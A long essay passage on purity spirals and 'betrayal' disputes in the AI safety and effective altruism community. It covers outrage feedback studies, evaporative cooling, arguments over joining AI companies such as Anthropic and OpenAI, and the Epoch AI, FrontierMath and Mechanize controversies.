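Users expressed more outrage after their earlier outrage drew more likes and shares, but only slightly more. If the feedback on a user's outrage doubled, say from five likes and shares to ten, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. At 3% a time, a user would need 24 such increases in a row to double her output of outrage. Her feedback would have to double each time, rising from five likes and shares to more than 80 million, so likes alone won't turn a mild critic into a zealot. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up across a network, and that politicians and others with large followings may see much bigger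 jumps in feedback.

The tweets are not proof that the feedback caused the outrage, because something else might have increased both. The same researchers therefore ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated Twitter. They conclude from all four studies that people learn from rewards and also copy what is normal around them. Likes had less effect on users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, and on people who had been tweeting for longer. Online rewards may therefore matter most for newcomers and moderates, and have less effect once they have learned what their audience wants.

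Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum can vote posts up or down. The studies suggest that writers there will express slightly more anger if readers reward it, and by the same kind of learning they should argue more carefully if readers reward that. The Twitter findings don't show which of these forum readers reward. They apply more directly to X, as Twitter is now called, where much of the quarrel over company jobs also takes place.

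Readers can also misjudge how angry other people are. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a message, and asked observers to judge the same messages. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. A researcher who reads thirty posts about Anthropic may therefore conclude that her colleagues are angrier than they are, and such mistakes encourage false enforcement.

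### When the moderates leave

The demand for commitment can also rise because less committed members leave, even if nobody competes or pretends. Yudkowsky described this in a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting the fastest atoms escape, which leaves the slower ones behind. He suggested that something similar happens to a group after a shock such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder. The most sceptical members, who had held the fanatics back, leave first. The remaining members argue among themselves, and their idea of a middle position shifts towards the fanatics' views.

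Yudkowsky was trying to explain a case from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954. When it didn't, they reported, believers who had waited together became keener to win converts. Festinger attributed this to the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. Yudkowsky thought that members leaving the group might be part of the explanation.

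The case itself is now in doubt. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly used Festinger's archived papers to argue that the group had been seeking converts before the date, that most members soon gave up the belief, and that the undercover researchers had influenced the people they were observing. If he is right, the group did not come back stronger, and Yudkowsky's theory of selective exit has lost its best-known example. Selective exit could still happen elsewhere, because a group's average commitment rises when its less committed members leave.

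Suppose a group has ten members, one at each level of strictness from 1 to 10, so the mean is 5.5. Members leave if they are more than 3 points below the mean, and those who remain work out a new mean after each round of departures. The members at 1 and 2 leave first, which raises the mean to 6.5. The member at 3 is now 3.5 points below the mean and leaves too. The mean rises to 7, and the member at 4 stays because they are exactly 3 points below it.

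| Distance members tolerate | Who leaves, round by round | Who remains | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2; then 3 | Seven members (4 to 10) | 7 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3; then 4; then 5 | Five members (6 to 10) | 8 |
| 1 | 1 to 4; then 5 and 6; then 7 | Three members (8 to 10) | 9 |

Nobody in the example changed their mind, but an outsider who compared the last group before and after the departures would see the average rise from 5.5 to 9 and might well conclude that its members had radicalised one another. The process stops by itself. Each departure narrows the range of views, and once the least strict member is close enough to the mean, nobody else has a reason to leave. It stops sooner if members can tolerate more disagreement. Yudkowsky similarly advised groups to wait well past the point at which throwing out an annoying dissenter seems justified, because once that person is gone,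 someone else will become the odd one out.

This result depends on only moderates leaving. If people also leave when they are more than 3 above the mean, the members at 9 and 10 leave along with those at 1 and 2, and the six who remain still have a mean of 5.5. Strict members sometimes leave groups they consider too soft, often to start a stricter one. Whether the original group becomes stricter therefore depends on whether moderates or strict members find it easier to leave.

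Selective exit can also happen at AI companies. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, the staff who stayed were presumably less worried on average. Critics who urge every cautious employee to resign might make the companies more reckless if they succeed. Some critics accept that risk because they think cautious staff achieve little there.

Moderates who stay but stop talking can have the same effect, since members judge the group by those who speak. Silence is easier to reverse than departure. The knitters who wrote privately to support Nathan Taylor had not left knitting, and he could have learned what they thought at any time by asking.

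### Whether the mechanisms add up

Selective exit stops once the remaining members are similar enough, but outbidding can start it again. When people tolerate a distance of 3, seven members remain. If the three strictest, at 8, 9 and 10, each move up one step to keep ahead of the others, the mean rises to about 7.4 and the member at 4 leaves. If the same three move up another step, the member at 5 leaves, followed by the member at 6. Although only three people changed their views, by two steps each, the group now has four members and a mean of 10, the position its most extreme member held at the start.

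Other combinations are harder to predict. If confident dissenters leave and timid ones stay, false enforcement gets easier, because nobody pushes back and the timid have a reason to prove themselves. But if the half-hearted leave because they are tired of pretending, most of those who remain are sincere and have less need to prove it by attacking others. A denunciation can earn likes and still make people who know its author wonder what he is hiding. Some of the small effects found in separate experiments may cancel out, so they don't simply add up to a spiral.

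To learn which mechanisms operate in AI safety, a researcher would have to follow the same people for several years. If individuals' public views on jobs at AI companies hardened, that would suggest outbidding or online reward, though new facts about the companies could have the same effect. If individuals' views stayed the same while the average view became stricter, the cause would be a change in who belongs or who speaks. To detect false enforcement, the researcher would also need anonymous answers to compare with what people say under their own names.

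## Whether working at an AI company counts as betrayal

Without such a study, we can follow a few people who have publicly argued about company jobs for years. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, defended tolerance in 2022 and now thinks he was wrong. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, believed in 2016 that safety people should join OpenAI. In November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was going to Anthropic, she responded on X with one word, "Sellout". Both became stricter and say they did so because of what the companies had done.

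### From engineers to safety staff

In 2022, Agrippa complained about ordinary engineering and sales jobs, but explicitly excluded people who believed that safety research requires building more capable AI. Agrippa thought effective altruists would shun a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry and saw no reason to treat ordinary AI engineers better.

The replies were divided. One person refused to associate with anyone doing serious work on AI capabilities. Another argued that less careful people would take the jobs if effective altruists avoided them, praised the researchers who had set up safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and said that ostracizing them "would be a huge error". Ngo thought engineering jobs were valuable training for later safety work, so the movement should stay charitable at least until people could learn as much by doing safety research directly. When someone asked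 him about this four years later, he said Agrippa had been much closer to the truth, but that they should both have asked whether anyone could separate safety research from capabilities research well enough to know whom to ostracize.

Agrippa also suggested a middle option between tolerance and shunning. Members of Agrippa's crypto investment group had to promise to give away everything they made beyond $2 million after tax, and the group did not presume good motives in anyone who hadn't made that promise. A comparable pledge from engineers would have been a costly signal, although Agrippa admitted that it wasn't obvious what they should pledge.

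By 2023 someone on the forum was pleading with members not to criticise safety staff who "sell out", so the criticism had presumably spread beyond engineers. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, told everyone at a frontier AI company to quit. She argued that joining had made some sense when the companies were small and a few people could still shape their culture, but that this ended around the launch of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win.

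Over three years, the critics widened their target from engineers to safety researchers, and then to a philosopher whose job would be to help describe how an AI model should behave. This looks like a rising threshold, the first sign of a purity spiral. But there is little evidence that Elmore gained standing on the EA Forum by raising the threshold. In an archived copy, her post had a score of 2, while a reply by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who called her advice overstated and probably harmful, had 52. Carlsmith's announcement had 137. Readers may have been voting on her tone rather than her conclusion, and she may have won more approval on X or among supporters of a pause.

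### The case against company work

Ngo makes the most detailed case that safety staff have sped up AI development. In *What just happened?* (2026), he traces the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers worked on it as a first step towards supervising AI systems more capable than humans, but it also turned language models into chatbots that people would pay to use.

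Ngo tells similar stories about all three leading companies. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, attracted safety researchers partly because a colleague argued that a model able to look things up would be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety methods at OpenAI, persuaded his new colleagues to take large language models seriously. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general language assistant as a direct way to tackle the safety problem, though such assistants barely existed at the time.

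Paul Christiano, who helped develop training with human feedback, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. This is good evidence that the technique improved the product, but weaker evidence that safety researchers brought powerful AI forward by years, because a company wanting a better chatbot would probably have tried something similar. Ngo isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have much power.

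Critics also say safety staff make the companies look respectable. Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that most safety work at frontier companies either helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to. Remmelt Ellen, another critic, thinks the companies use safety work to avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. If they are right, safety employees contribute to the companies' commercial products even if they never work on them directly. Neither critic measures how much safety work influences regulators or recruits.

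#### Silence

Elmore thinks company jobs do the most harm by keeping people quiet about the danger. She includes people who have never worked at a company but who hope to, who cooperate with its staff, or who defer to friends there. This is a reason to worry about the whole community even if every employee does useful work.

Employees can also sign away their right to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic both used secret agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) calls Anthropic's agreements bad but says the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 interview with Shapira, Elmore still spoke as if the practice continued.

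Most people who keep quiet do so without a contract that requires it. Ngo could not find any public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while he worked there. Ngo accepts that few people attack their employer in public, but expects more from the leader of a movement. Cotton-Barratt's impression is that people who want jobs in AI policy face stronger pressure to keep quiet than people who deal with the companies. He also thinks that company work can give people expertise and a larger audience.

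Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish on anything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. In his essay, he gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He published the essay before his first day, so what he writes after three years at the company will be better evidence of whether the arrangement works.

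#### Money and judgement

A person who stays free to speak may still come to see things as the company does. Ngo admits that he joined OpenAI largely to be close to power and prestige. When he reread an old post that questioned the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he was horrified to find that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote when he left that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions.

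Shares in the company are the most obvious source of bias. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares when his judgement about safety might one day reduce their value. Another Anthropic employee replied that he had hardly ever noticed his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company, and thought his social environment and his wish to keep a good job biased him more. Somebody pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, and Ngo's forgotten vote is a fair example.

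Carlsmith decided to keep the shares for now and said he might give them up later. He wanted money to donate, but also security, freedom and perhaps the means to raise children. The other employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. The pledge is a costly signal, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a person who wants to give away as much as possible still wants the company's value to rise.

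### Promises that the companies revised

Many people in AI safety trusted Anthropic because they thought it had promised restraint. Dustin Moskovitz and at least one other early investor came away from conversations with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic began releasing models that did. Some of its employees have said that holding back was a priority at the time, but never a commitment. Carlsmith thinks that breaking such a commitment would count against the company, but he points out that it had held back to its own disadvantage, which suggests that its reluctance was genuine while it lasted.

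Anthropic did put other promises in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, describes the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous, and the company pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new terms, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

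Elmore told Shapira that Anthropic had dropped its commitments twice, each time saying that it knew better than before. An Anthropic researcher who helped write the first version of the policy had argued to her that such conditional commitments were the right approach. She asked what more evidence people needed.

Someone who thinks promises matter can still defend the change, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. When Steven Adler left OpenAI, he said that even a company that wants to be responsible has to reckon with others that cut corners, according to Fortune (2025). But a promise that holds only when a company is well ahead offers little protection in a close race, when the temptation to skip safeguards is strongest.

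The change seriously weakens the argument for working at Anthropic for anyone who joined because the company had promised to stop. Carlsmith's case for joining still holds because he had never assumed that the company would keep such a pledge. Three months before the change, he wrote that he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic to act against its commercial interests at great cost, and that competition exposed the limits of voluntary policies.

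### The case for company work

The oldest argument for taking these jobs is that somebody else will take them otherwise. It can be written as a comparison between an applicant and her replacement:

benefit of taking the job = (her safety work − the replacement's safety work) − (harm she does by speeding up AI − harm the replacement would do)

Suppose that if an applicant turns down a job at an AI company, the person hired instead would do 2 units of good through safety work and 10 units of harm by speeding up development. If the applicant would do 5 units of good and the same 10 of harm, she makes the world better by 3 by taking the job, even though her work does more harm than good on its own. If her greater ability would raise the harm to 14 units, she makes the world worse by 1. If she could do 4 units of good at a non-profit, she should go there in either case.

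Rogero disputes the argument on each of these points. He doubts a newcomer would improve safety much, thinks people overlook promising work in policy, and would not want humanity's future to depend on his "not being too good at my job".

Ngo instead objects to the argument's assumption that the replacement would be careless. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the people racing one another included researchers who cared about safety. Each could defend going faster by saying that someone else would do it anyway, and sometimes that person was another safety researcher with the same excuse. He therefore advises people to choose as if they were also deciding for many others in a similar position. Carlsmith considers a version of this reasoning for whole companies and finds it incomplete. Some competitors say openly that they will press ahead whatever others do, so a careful company can't stop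 them by setting an example.

#### Doing the work where the models are

Carlsmith's own reasons are more specific than a general hope of having influence. Anthropic writes a constitution, a document describing how its model Claude should think and behave. Carlsmith expects such documents to matter more as models gain power, and he thinks his training suits him to the work. He also wants to learn from people who build frontier models whether the safety methods he has written about would work in practice.

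He raises a good objection to his own plan. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. He answers that following instructions can also lead to disaster, that a document's content may affect how well a model obeys it, and that people might misuse even an obedient model. He also allows that other work at Anthropic may suit him better.

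Even Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research. But he expects them to use any discovery that also makes their products more capable, and he warns that an employee may not be free to take a discovery elsewhere. As for training, he argues that the companies hire so selectively that anyone who gets a research job there could already do good research somewhere else. This weakens Ngo's 2022 argument, at least for researchers.

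#### Changing decisions from inside

Companies can do things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example for the industry, publishing evidence about dangerous behaviour in their own models, and supporting regulation as people who know the technology. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that this outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that even if he were wrong about the company as a whole, it could still be right for him to work there, as long as his own work did good.

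Rogero thinks employees have little chance of steering a company. They would have to gain influence, keep their own views while gaining it, push against the company's financial interests, and survive the reaction. He is also sceptical about whistleblowing. Junior staff may never see the important information, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and a warning that seems obvious to an engineer may not persuade a politician.

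Jason, a commenter on the EA Forum, asked Elmore what would happen if all the effective altruists left the companies at once. She answered that almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement outside them would become clearer and more effective. She and the people who defend working at the companies therefore disagree about a question of fact, which is whether safety staff have any influence to lose. Outsiders can rarely tell, because decisions that employees prevent leave little trace. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, which suggests that safety-minded staff either could not save it or did not want to.

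Shapira, who supports Elmore's group, suggested that applicants might have more power before they join. If the people Anthropic most wants to hire jointly set conditions, such as being free to say publicly that somebody should stop the company, they might get them. Jason proposed that new employees safeguard themselves by living well below their salary, keeping friends outside the company, and publishing in advance the events that would make them leave. Carlsmith promised to stay financially able to leave, and to quit if he decided he had made a mistake, but he didn't name a specific event that would make him quit.

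### Whether moderates think more clearly

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, has defended cooperation with the companies on different grounds. He calls people who campaign for burdensome restrictions "radicals" and people who look for easy measures that companies might adopt "moderates". He considers himself a moderate, though he is excited about many radical projects.

Shlegeris argues that moderates spend much of their time trying to persuade engineers who know a lot about AI and will notice if a detail is wrong. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and need a reason to pay attention. He thinks this makes many campaigners careless, and that they repeat slogans when they should be checking their claims. He says this doesn't prove that moderates have the better strategy.

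Yudkowsky objected that moderates are people who have been rewarded for sounding reasonable. He cited two earlier Open Philanthropy reports. One gave a median estimate of roughly 2050 for human-level AI, and in the other Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Others accused Yudkowsky of misdescribing Carlsmith's report and pointed out that a person can hold extreme beliefs while using moderate methods. That seems right, and Carlsmith is a good example, since he now thinks the risk is much higher and joined Anthropic anyway.

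Another reader pointed out that the engineers who correct a moderate's mistakes share a worldview, so they may not notice the mistakes that come from it. A third thought friendship was the bigger problem, because it is hard to believe that people you know and like are doing something terrible.

Shlegeris agreed that moderates speak less freely about the companies. He thought this harmed the group's thinking more than his own, since he could say harsher things in private, including in fairly large groups. But people outside those groups can't correct him, and if they try to judge how worried moderates are, they will see only the milder part of what moderates say.

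Shlegeris's essay gives less support to company jobs than it first appears to. He works outside the companies and writes that working inside them poses substantial risks to a person's thinking. When someone asked whether his approach had succeeded, he pointed to companies that were studying AI control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted) and planning to some extent to adopt it. On that evidence, a person can influence a frontier company without joining one.

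### Criticism, refusal and shunning

Someone who thinks Carlsmith was wrong to join an AI company can say so and still have dinner with him. Refusing to recommend or fund such work is a bigger step, and ending the friendship is a much bigger one.

Criticism is easy to find, and much of it is calm. In the most popular reply on the archived copy of Carlsmith's essay, a commenter asked what would persuade him that Anthropic should drop out of the race. Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Elmore agreed but was much harsher. She told Shapira that Carlsmith knew better, had joined because it was the most exciting thing he could do, and "just let himself be weak". She can't verify this claim about his motives, and he had already described his aims, doubts and financial interest at length.

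Refusing to recommend company work is less common but well documented. Rogero says he always answers no when software engineers ask whether they should work at a frontier company, and he sends them to organisations such as METR and Redwood. Ellen wrote privately to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism, objecting that its list of recommended jobs included support and product roles at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine months later he published the letter and reported that 80,000 Hours had removed one of those jobs and changed little else. Clear cases of a funder rejecting someone over a company job are harder to find, and the field's largest funder views Anthropic favourably.

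Ngo urges people to consider whom they work for, fund and affiliate with, but his test is whether someone will talk honestly about what went wrong, which a person could do while still employed at OpenAI.

#### Calls for stigma

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for people in the AI industry to face moral stigma and ostracism as "traitors to our species" until they left and helped to expose their former employers. He argued that years of polite persuasion had failed, and that nobody would believe warnings of extinction from people who refused to condemn those causing the danger.

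This argument has some merit, because it does look odd to say that a friend's employer may kill everyone and then ask cheerfully how work is going. But Miller is also asking people to prove they mean what they say by condemning others. The experiments on false enforcement suggest that this kind of demand gives people with doubts a reason to hide them.

Some participants who shared Miller's alarm still rejected his language. One preferred to call the work evil rather than the person, because someone who has been condemned has less reason to change gradually. Another believed that most company staff were contributing to the worst atrocity in history and had joined protests outside the offices, but he asked how to take a firm moral stance without losing all his friends. One safety researcher at OpenAI, who belongs to the group the stigma is meant to influence, said that the thread, in which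 others had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, made him less willing to talk to such people.

Elmore has put a version of Miller's proposal into practice. In her farewell post to the EA Forum she wrote, "If you work for an AI lab, we will not be friends", though she offered help to anyone who wanted to leave or reveal wrongdoing. She also said she would avoid parties where she had to be nice to company staff, and would not show respect to her readers' "compromised friends". In the interview with Shapira she went further and said it would be just for people who knowingly impose such a risk to go to prison, after a proper trial and perhaps with leniency for those who cooperated. Shapira did not agree.

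In her farewell post, Elmore came close to punishing association, the second sign of a purity spiral, because she reproached people merely for staying friendly with company staff. One reader who had given $30,000 to PauseAI objected to being dismissed along with everyone else. Another cited a poll of forum users in which 13% never wanted human-level AI built, 26% wanted some kind of pause now and 21% wanted one if a particular event occurred. Only 5% wanted to speed up development. Many of the people Elmore was leaving therefore agreed with her about the danger, and even about a pause, but disagreed about whether to stay friends with company staff.

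#### How common shunning is

Most of the available evidence suggests shunning is rare. Carlsmith received friendly replies and good wishes, and Elmore said she could not stand people congratulating him. After he moved, he was a guest on *Consciousness and Competition*, a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought. A MIRI researcher who wrote *Why I'm joining Anthropic* kept an affiliation with MIRI, which is critical of the companies.

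The critics also describe pressure to keep quiet. Agrippa felt unable even to raise the subject without seeming uncharitable. Ngo blames the community's failures partly on an extreme fear of criticising powerful people in public. A reader of Elmore's farewell post thought conformity and fear of social risk were the main reasons so few people openly opposed jobs at AI companies. If they are right, the usual problem has been too little criticism, and some of the harshness may come from people who feel they were ignored for years.

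Carlsmith's treatment is weak evidence of how the community treats other company staff, because he was well known and well liked before he moved. A junior engineer at OpenAI might lose friends without anyone writing about it. An anonymous survey could show whether company staff have lost friends, collaborators or grants because of their jobs. Until someone runs one, the clearest departure in this dispute is Elmore's, which was the reverse of selective exit because she was one of the EA Forum's strictest members.

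## The dispute over Epoch AI and Mechanize

Before Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout in November 2025, she had used the same word about Matthew Barnett, who wanted AI to advance faster. Barnett had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies and forecasts trends in AI. In April 2025 he and two colleagues launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. The next month, Barnett wrote on the EA Forum that a prominent effective altruist had called him a "sellout and traitor" on X, and people who replied identified her as Elmore. Whether he deserved the label depends on what Epoch's donors had paid for and what he had led people to believe.

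### A forecasting group with safety-minded donors

Jaime Sevilla and Tamay Besiroglu helped found Epoch in 2022 and became its director and associate director. That June, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $1.96 million to Epoch. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch's work as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting transformative AI, and lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. By April 2024, Open Philanthropy had given about $13.2 million in total, according to the donor list in Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025.

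Epoch also raised money and advertised jobs on the EA Forum, so many readers understandably took it for a safety organisation. But a good forecast of what AI will soon be able to do is as useful to people who want to build it as to people who want to stop them. When Mechanize launched, one of the first people to reply on the forum asked whether Epoch had ever focused on safety.

Sevilla said he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. In April 2025 he put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humans at 15%, worried more about concentrated power than about a violent takeover by AI, and on balance favoured faster development. He said his staff held a range of views. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known forecasts of very fast AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's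 work even though he disagreed with both.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch had already lost some trust by then. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which scored 25.2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

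A few weeks later a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Fortune (2025) attributes the post to an Epoch contractor. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to the post as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six of them had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access.

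OpenAI's access to the problems mattered even if it never trained a model on them. A company that can only submit a finished model to Epoch learns how good that model is, but one that has the problems and answers can test dozens of small or half-trained models and keep the design changes that raise the score. A commenter on the post thought some contributors had meant to help build a warning system for dangerous AI and had instead given OpenAI a target. Another commenter helped explain this objection but still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm because it informed the public.

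Besiroglu admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had barred it from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that it should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a somewhat different account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch had told some contributors but not others. It was also still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, although Besiroglu had written as if that set already existed.

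People could share this complaint about disclosure whatever they thought about the pace of AI. One LessWrong reader objected only to Epoch's concealment, not to its taking OpenAI's money or to OpenAI having the solutions. Epoch could have met that complaint by telling every mathematician about the sponsor before they started. Disclosure would not have satisfied Mechanize's critics, because the company's founders had announced their plans openly.

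### The launch of Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil said that Mechanize would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn real jobs by trial and error, and would also produce tests and training data. They aimed to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. Dyos (2025) reported on the backlash in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

Some of the criticism spread to Epoch. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) mentions fears that Mechanize would damage Epoch's reputation and describes a sarcastic post by an Epoch director about the launch. But Epoch's official account shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, and the person who raised the matter on the EA Forum took this as tacit approval.

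Sevilla stayed at Epoch but was also criticised, after he wrote that he "selfishly" wanted his family and friends to benefit from AI and that a ten-year delay might matter a great deal to his older relatives. Several forum users thought that someone in his job should weigh everybody's interests equally. Another replied that nobody would have minded him loving his family if he had held different views about AI. This is probably right, because many people who campaign for a pause also say they fear for their children.

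### The argument on the EA Forum

Barnett answered his critics on 31 May 2025 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, his thread on the EA Forum. He wrote that he still considered himself an effective altruist because he believed in using evidence to do good and in giving moral weight to foreigners and animals. In his view, slowing AI down had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more than those principles did, even though the case for it rested on doubtful assumptions. He compared the reaction to the behaviour of a cult.

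Michael Dickens replied that the accusation was not about founding a company. He first wrote that Barnett had taken safety funding from people who wanted to slow AI down and was now allegedly using the results to speed it up, which Dickens thought would be a betrayal. Chris Leong, another critic of Mechanize, replied that the funders seemed to want to understand AI trends better without accidentally speeding up development, rather than to slow it down. Dickens corrected his comment to say that the funders had wanted to use those trends to make AI safer. He added that he didn't know what results Mechanize was using, but would be surprised if Barnett's knowledge of AI trends had played no part in his decision to start a company.

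Barnett denied the charge. He said that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, that none of the philanthropic money had gone into it, and that it did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. He also rejected the idea that accepting a salary from a charity obliged him to follow its donors' wishes forever.

Leong thought the word "meaningfully" left Barnett's denial wide open to interpretation. Barnett objected that people were treating an accusation as credible even though nobody had offered evidence and he had clearly denied it. Leong answered that many in the community, himself included, had been too quick to believe OpenAI and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and EA donor later convicted of fraud. Leong had reason to ask exactly what Barnett was denying, but Barnett could hardly prove that he would never use anything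 he had learned at Epoch.

The votes are not evidence that the forum silenced Barnett. His post had a score of −1 when Leong, who found it unpersuasive, asked people not to vote it below zero because it deserved a hearing. In an archived copy it had 71, and a reply by Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had 124. Nanda called Elmore's tweet unreasonable and saw no betrayal of Epoch's funders, who he thought had made a fair trade with people who shared some of their values. But he expected Mechanize to do harm, and thought effective altruists could reasonably criticise it and decline to give its founders the informal help that members usually give one another. Someone asked him which ways of withholding that help would be reasonable. These could range from not recommending the company to job-seekers to not inviting Barnett to dinner.

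### The damage to shared trust

Leong made a broader argument that did not depend on whether Barnett had reused Epoch's data. He said forecasting groups do better work if they hire people who disagree about AI risk, because the disagreement helps correct for bias, and learn more if outside researchers talk to them freely. He thought both practices would suffer if the less worried staff later used what they had learned to profit from speeding up AI, because funders would become wary of hiring sceptics and researchers would say less. He called this "burning of the commons", meaning that a few people had used up trust that everybody relied on. He conceded that no clear norm had forbidden it, but said norms have to start somewhere.

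An Epoch employee replied on LessWrong that this attitude was "a recipe for creating an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will naturally use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that the safety community would be badly served by relying only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. Like the charity whose promise kept out dissenters, a funder that supports only forecasters who already share its fears can't treat their agreement as independent evidence.

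Leong answered that people should listen to the best forecasters whatever their views, but that funders could still ask whether a group's staff were likely to do harm later. Others pointed out that many professions restrict what people do with knowledge they gain at work. The Epoch employee accepted this for doctors and lawyers, who agree to long-established rules in advance, but did not think Epoch's staff had agreed to anything similar.

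Another commenter asked what Leong would say about people who leave OpenAI over safety and then use what they learned there to criticise it. If former colleagues may not use knowledge against the interests of those who shared it, these critics are guilty too. When the commenter pressed him on what the misuse was in this case, Leong said that the founders were "recklessly accelerating AI". The commenter replied that this was then the real complaint, rather than broken trust. That seems largely right, because Leong objected far more to what the founders did with their knowledge than to their having used it. Researchers might still speak less freely to forecasters after Mechanize, as he feared.

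### Three standards of betrayal

People in the dispute used "betrayal" for at least three things: breaking an agreement, misrepresenting one's views, and acting on a sincere disagreement.

No public evidence shows that Barnett broke an agreement. Open Philanthropy's description of the 2022 grant mentions studying trends and forecasting, which Epoch did, and does not mention slowing AI. Barnett believed that no grant that funded his salary had made slowing AI a condition, and his critics did not produce one that had. They also did not show that Mechanize had taken Epoch's data or tools. The charge remains unproven, though a full grant agreement or an employment contract might contain terms that nobody quoted.

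Jason, the commenter who had questioned Elmore about employees leaving AI companies, thought an obligation could exist without a written condition. He said he would call a lawyer a traitor for spending several years gaining skill and reputation at an environmental charity and then moving straight to a well-paid job with a timber company. He noted that governments often restrict what officials can do for a limited time after they leave, partly to avoid the appearance of wrongdoing. Even so, he said he would probably acquit Barnett.

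Barnett's posts are good evidence that he did not misrepresent his views. In February 2024 he asked on the EA Forum why so few effective altruists had explored the case for speeding AI up. In April he wrote that aligning AI with human wishes would probably be fairly easy, and that accelerating AI was plausibly much better than delaying it. That post had a score of 134 in the archived copy, and Cotton-Barratt thanked him for keeping such views in the discussion. One of Barnett's defenders said he had argued publicly against a slowdown for at least two and a half years. Erich Grunewald, another forum user, added that people can't be disloyal to a cause they never believed in, although Grunewald was less sure whether Barnett had been disloyal to the community.

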